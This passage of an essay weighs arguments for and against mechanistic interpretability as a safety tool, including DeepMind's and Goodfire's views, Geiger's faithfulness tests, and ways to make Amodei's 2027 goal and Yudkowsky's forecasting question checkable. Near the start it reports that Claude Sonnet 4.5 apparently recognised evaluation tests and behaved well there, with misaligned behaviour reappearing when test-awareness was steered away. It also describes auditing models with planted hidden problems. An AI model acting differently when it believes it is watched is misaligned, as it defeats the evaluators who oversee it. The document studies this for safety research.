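Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that any summary of a model leaves out its edge cases, where risks often arise. A partial explanation would then be weakest where safety researchers need it most. DeepMind's team responds with the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had fallen to 0%, apparently because it recognised the tests. Anthropic's researchers subtracted its activations on a prompt about talking to a real user from those on a prompt about being tested. When they removed the resulting direction while the model ran, the rate rose to roughly 8%. They got this result despite having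 a very incomplete picture of what was happening inside the model.

This is a good example of partial understanding being useful. It also suggests an answer to Geiger, who said in his talk that he hadn't yet seen a setting where steering was clearly the right tool. A prompt can't easily persuade a suspicious model that a test is real. However, steering can have side effects, and the DeepMind team says it is hard to verify that a change in behaviour comes from reduced awareness of being tested. Steering itself might have caused some of the 8%.

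The steering result and the argument about edge cases support different conclusions. The result gave Anthropic a reason to distrust a reassuring test. It couldn't show that the model had no other dangerous tendencies, and nobody claimed it did.

A weak method can also add a lot if it catches different problems from the other methods. Let behavioural tests miss 40% of dangerous models and an internal check miss 75%. If the two kinds of miss are independent, together they miss

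0.40 × 0.75 = 0.30

or 30%. If the internal check catches only models that the tests would have caught anyway, they still miss 40%. So to judge a partial method, we need to know which problems it finds.

Part of this disagreement is about deadlines. DeepMind's team wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and gives particular weight to the possibility that human-level AI arrives within two to five years. A researcher who expects to have 40 years could accept all of the team's evidence and still work on reverse-engineering whole networks.

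#### Whether the tools hold up as models become more capable

Interpreting a more capable model is a different challenge from interpreting a larger one. Most of the successes so far explain how a model picks its next token on a short prompt. The behaviours that now worry people involve long chains of reasoning, many turns of conversation and the use of outside tools. A model that writes 20,000 tokens during a task makes 20,000 such choices, and earlier ones affect later ones through the text. The DeepMind team reports that most existing techniques work poorly in these settings. It adds that when researchers disable part of a network, other parts often compensate, which makes the results hard to interpret.

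More capable models could help interpretability in two ways. Researchers can't study how a model behaves when it recognises a test until they have a model that can. Better models can also do more of the work of interpreting other models. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* argues that automated agents will let interpretability tools keep pace with the frontier. Such agents would have plenty to do, since Goodfire estimated in 2025 that there were fewer than 150 full-time interpretability researchers in the world. But Goodfire sells interpretability, and agents can misinterpret features just as people can.

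To settle this, someone would have to apply the same tool, with the same effort, to several generations of models, on tasks that grow harder as the models improve. In most published cases, the tool and the task changed along with the model.

#### Whether anyone can understand a complex system from its parts

Hendrycks and Hiscott's most general argument is that neural networks are complex systems, in which huge numbers of components interact weakly and the whole behaves in ways that no single component does. Meteorologists forecast the weather without following every molecule, and Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that researchers should likewise start from patterns across many neurons, an approach called representation engineering, rather than from individual neurons or circuits. As evidence, they note that removing entire layers often leaves a model's overall behaviour unchanged.

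That observation is weaker evidence than it looks, because spare capacity makes it harder to work out what a part does but doesn't show that the part does nothing worth knowing. An aircraft that can fly with one engine out, for example, still relies on its engines to fly.

Goodfire agrees that models are complex systems but draws the opposite conclusion. Biologists have learned a great deal about living things by studying them at several levels, even though their measurements are imperfect, whereas interpretability researchers can record every activation and repeat any experiment. Goodfire also cites work suggesting that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them by rotation, which people could understand without tracing every low-level computation.

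Both sides therefore accept that people understand complex systems at some level above the smallest parts. They disagree about whether features and circuits are at the right level. Researchers can use Geiger's method, causal abstraction, to check whether a description with a few variables matches what a large system does. The mathematics was developed partly to analyse data about weather and brains, two of the skeptics' own examples. Geiger thinks the method suits neural networks better than the weather, because researchers can change any part of a network and run it again.

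Researchers have found circuits for simple tasks such as naming state capitals, so the claim that they can't understand networks from their parts at all is too strong. A skeptic can more plausibly claim that the behaviours important for safety have no short description in terms of features or circuits. That could be true, and Goodfire admits that nobody knows how much of a model's behaviour researchers will eventually be able to explain.

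### Wording a claim that can be checked

Geiger wants researchers to state their criteria for success in advance, because he thinks parts of the field have taken advantage of not having any. A claim about frontier models should name the model, the date, the units researchers will explain and what fraction of them, a test of faithfulness, the simpler tool the method must beat, and the decision at stake. A claim about size alone can omit the simpler tool and the decision, as long as nobody uses it to argue about safety.

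The test of faithfulness is the part people most often leave vague, but Geiger gives a simple example of a precise one. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher thinks that certain activations hold the sum of the first two. The researcher runs the network on 1, 2, 3 and on 4, 5, 6, then copies those activations from the second run into the first. If the hypothesis is right, the network should compute 9 + 3 and answer 12. If the activations held only the first number, it would compute 4 + 2 + 3 and answer 9. If they held the total, it would answer 15. The researcher repeats this over many such pairs and scores the hypothesis by the share of correct predictions, which anyone can check.

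A user of Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events, turned Casper's predictions into a fairly good public question. *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen* set a deadline of 26 May 2025 and required a model no more than 20 points below Claude Sonnet on Arena, a ranking based on users' votes. Under the usual formula for such rankings, a model 20 points below Sonnet would win about 47% of votes against it, so the condition excludes toy models. The question resolved to "no". Its weakness is that it counts all ten items equally. Three had already happened, so the result shows only that fewer than five of the other seven did, not which ones.

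Amodei's goal and a question by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, are both much looser:

| Part of the claim | Amodei's goal | Yudkowsky's question |
|---|---|---|
| Model and date | No model named; "by 2027" | Any large language model; end of 2026 |
| Unit | "Model problems" | A useful internal pattern unfamiliar in 2006 |
| Fraction | "Most", of an unstated total | One is enough |
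| Faithfulness test | "Reliably", with no error rate | None |
| Simpler tool to beat | None | None |
| Decision at stake | None in the goal itself | None |

#### Amodei's goal for 2027

"By 2027" could mean before the year starts or before it ends. More importantly, nobody has a complete list of the problems in a real model, so nobody can say whether a method has found most of them. If most problems are visible in the model's behaviour, Anthropic could also meet the goal as worded with interpretability methods that add nothing to ordinary testing.

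Anthropic's goal for 2027 is separate from a forecast in the same essay, though the two are easy to confuse. Amodei would "bet strongly" that within five to ten years, so between 2030 and 2035, interpretability will be a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI, which he calls an "MRI for AI". If Anthropic misses its 2027 goal, the forecast could still prove correct.

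To make the goal checkable, an outside team could take the company's most capable released model on a stated date, make 100 copies with a different hidden problem planted in each, and mix them with 100 clean copies. Auditors with access to the internals would have to find at least 60 of the problems and wrongly flag no more than ten clean copies. The threshold is 60 rather than 51 because a method that finds only half of such problems in the long run would still find 51 or more out of 100 nearly half the time, but 60 or more only about 3% of the time.

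A second team with the same budget, but no access to the internals, would attempt the same task. If it found 58, the result would be little evidence for interpretability. The company would also have to state beforehand what it would do with a real model that failed the audit. The exercise Amodei describes in his essay involved a single planted problem. Several teams found it, and some made good use of interpretability tools. That was worthwhile practice, but one problem is too few to show whether a method finds most problems.

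Even this version of the claim has gaps. Planted problems may be easier to find than ones that arise in ordinary training. Amodei shares Dubach's worry about training a model on the results of interpretability tools, and also warns developers against consulting those results too often during training. The claim should therefore specify that the developer did not use the same tool to correct the model.

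#### Yudkowsky's question about unfamiliar patterns

Manifold's *By the end of 2026, will we have transparency into any useful internal pattern* requires something narrower than general understanding. Yudkowsky doubts that researchers can find whatever lets language models do things that older programs couldn't, such as talk like a person. He suspects they can find only the kinds of representation that AI and cognitive science already knew about in 2006, such as the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in France. He rules out several discoveries in advance, including a map of spatial coordinates and any standard statistical or biologically inspired algorithm from before 2007.

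Some of this wording is good, because it sets a deadline, requires only a single case for a "yes", and includes exclusions that settle many arguments in advance. Yudkowsky resolves the question by his personal judgement, though, so other people can predict his verdict but not check it. The helix that Goodfire mentions is a hard case. Mathematicians understood helices and rotations long before 2006, but it isn't obvious that anyone in cognitive science had proposed that a mind adds numbers by rotating them. Whether the helix counts as unfamiliar therefore depends on whether we consider the mathematics or its use.

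The question also may not measure what Yudkowsky intends. He wants to know whether anyone has even an inkling of how language models do what older AI couldn't. They may do it by combining a very large number of patterns that were each familiar in 2006, in which case researchers could explain the ability completely and the answer to his question would still be "no".

A better version would start with an ability that no program had in 2006, such as inventing a new joke that people find funny, and name a particular model that has it. Researchers would have to predict how specified changes to the model's internals alter its jokes better than people who had seen only its prompts and outputs could. If the novelty of the pattern still mattered, a panel could search for a publication from before 2007 that describes the same representation with the same function.
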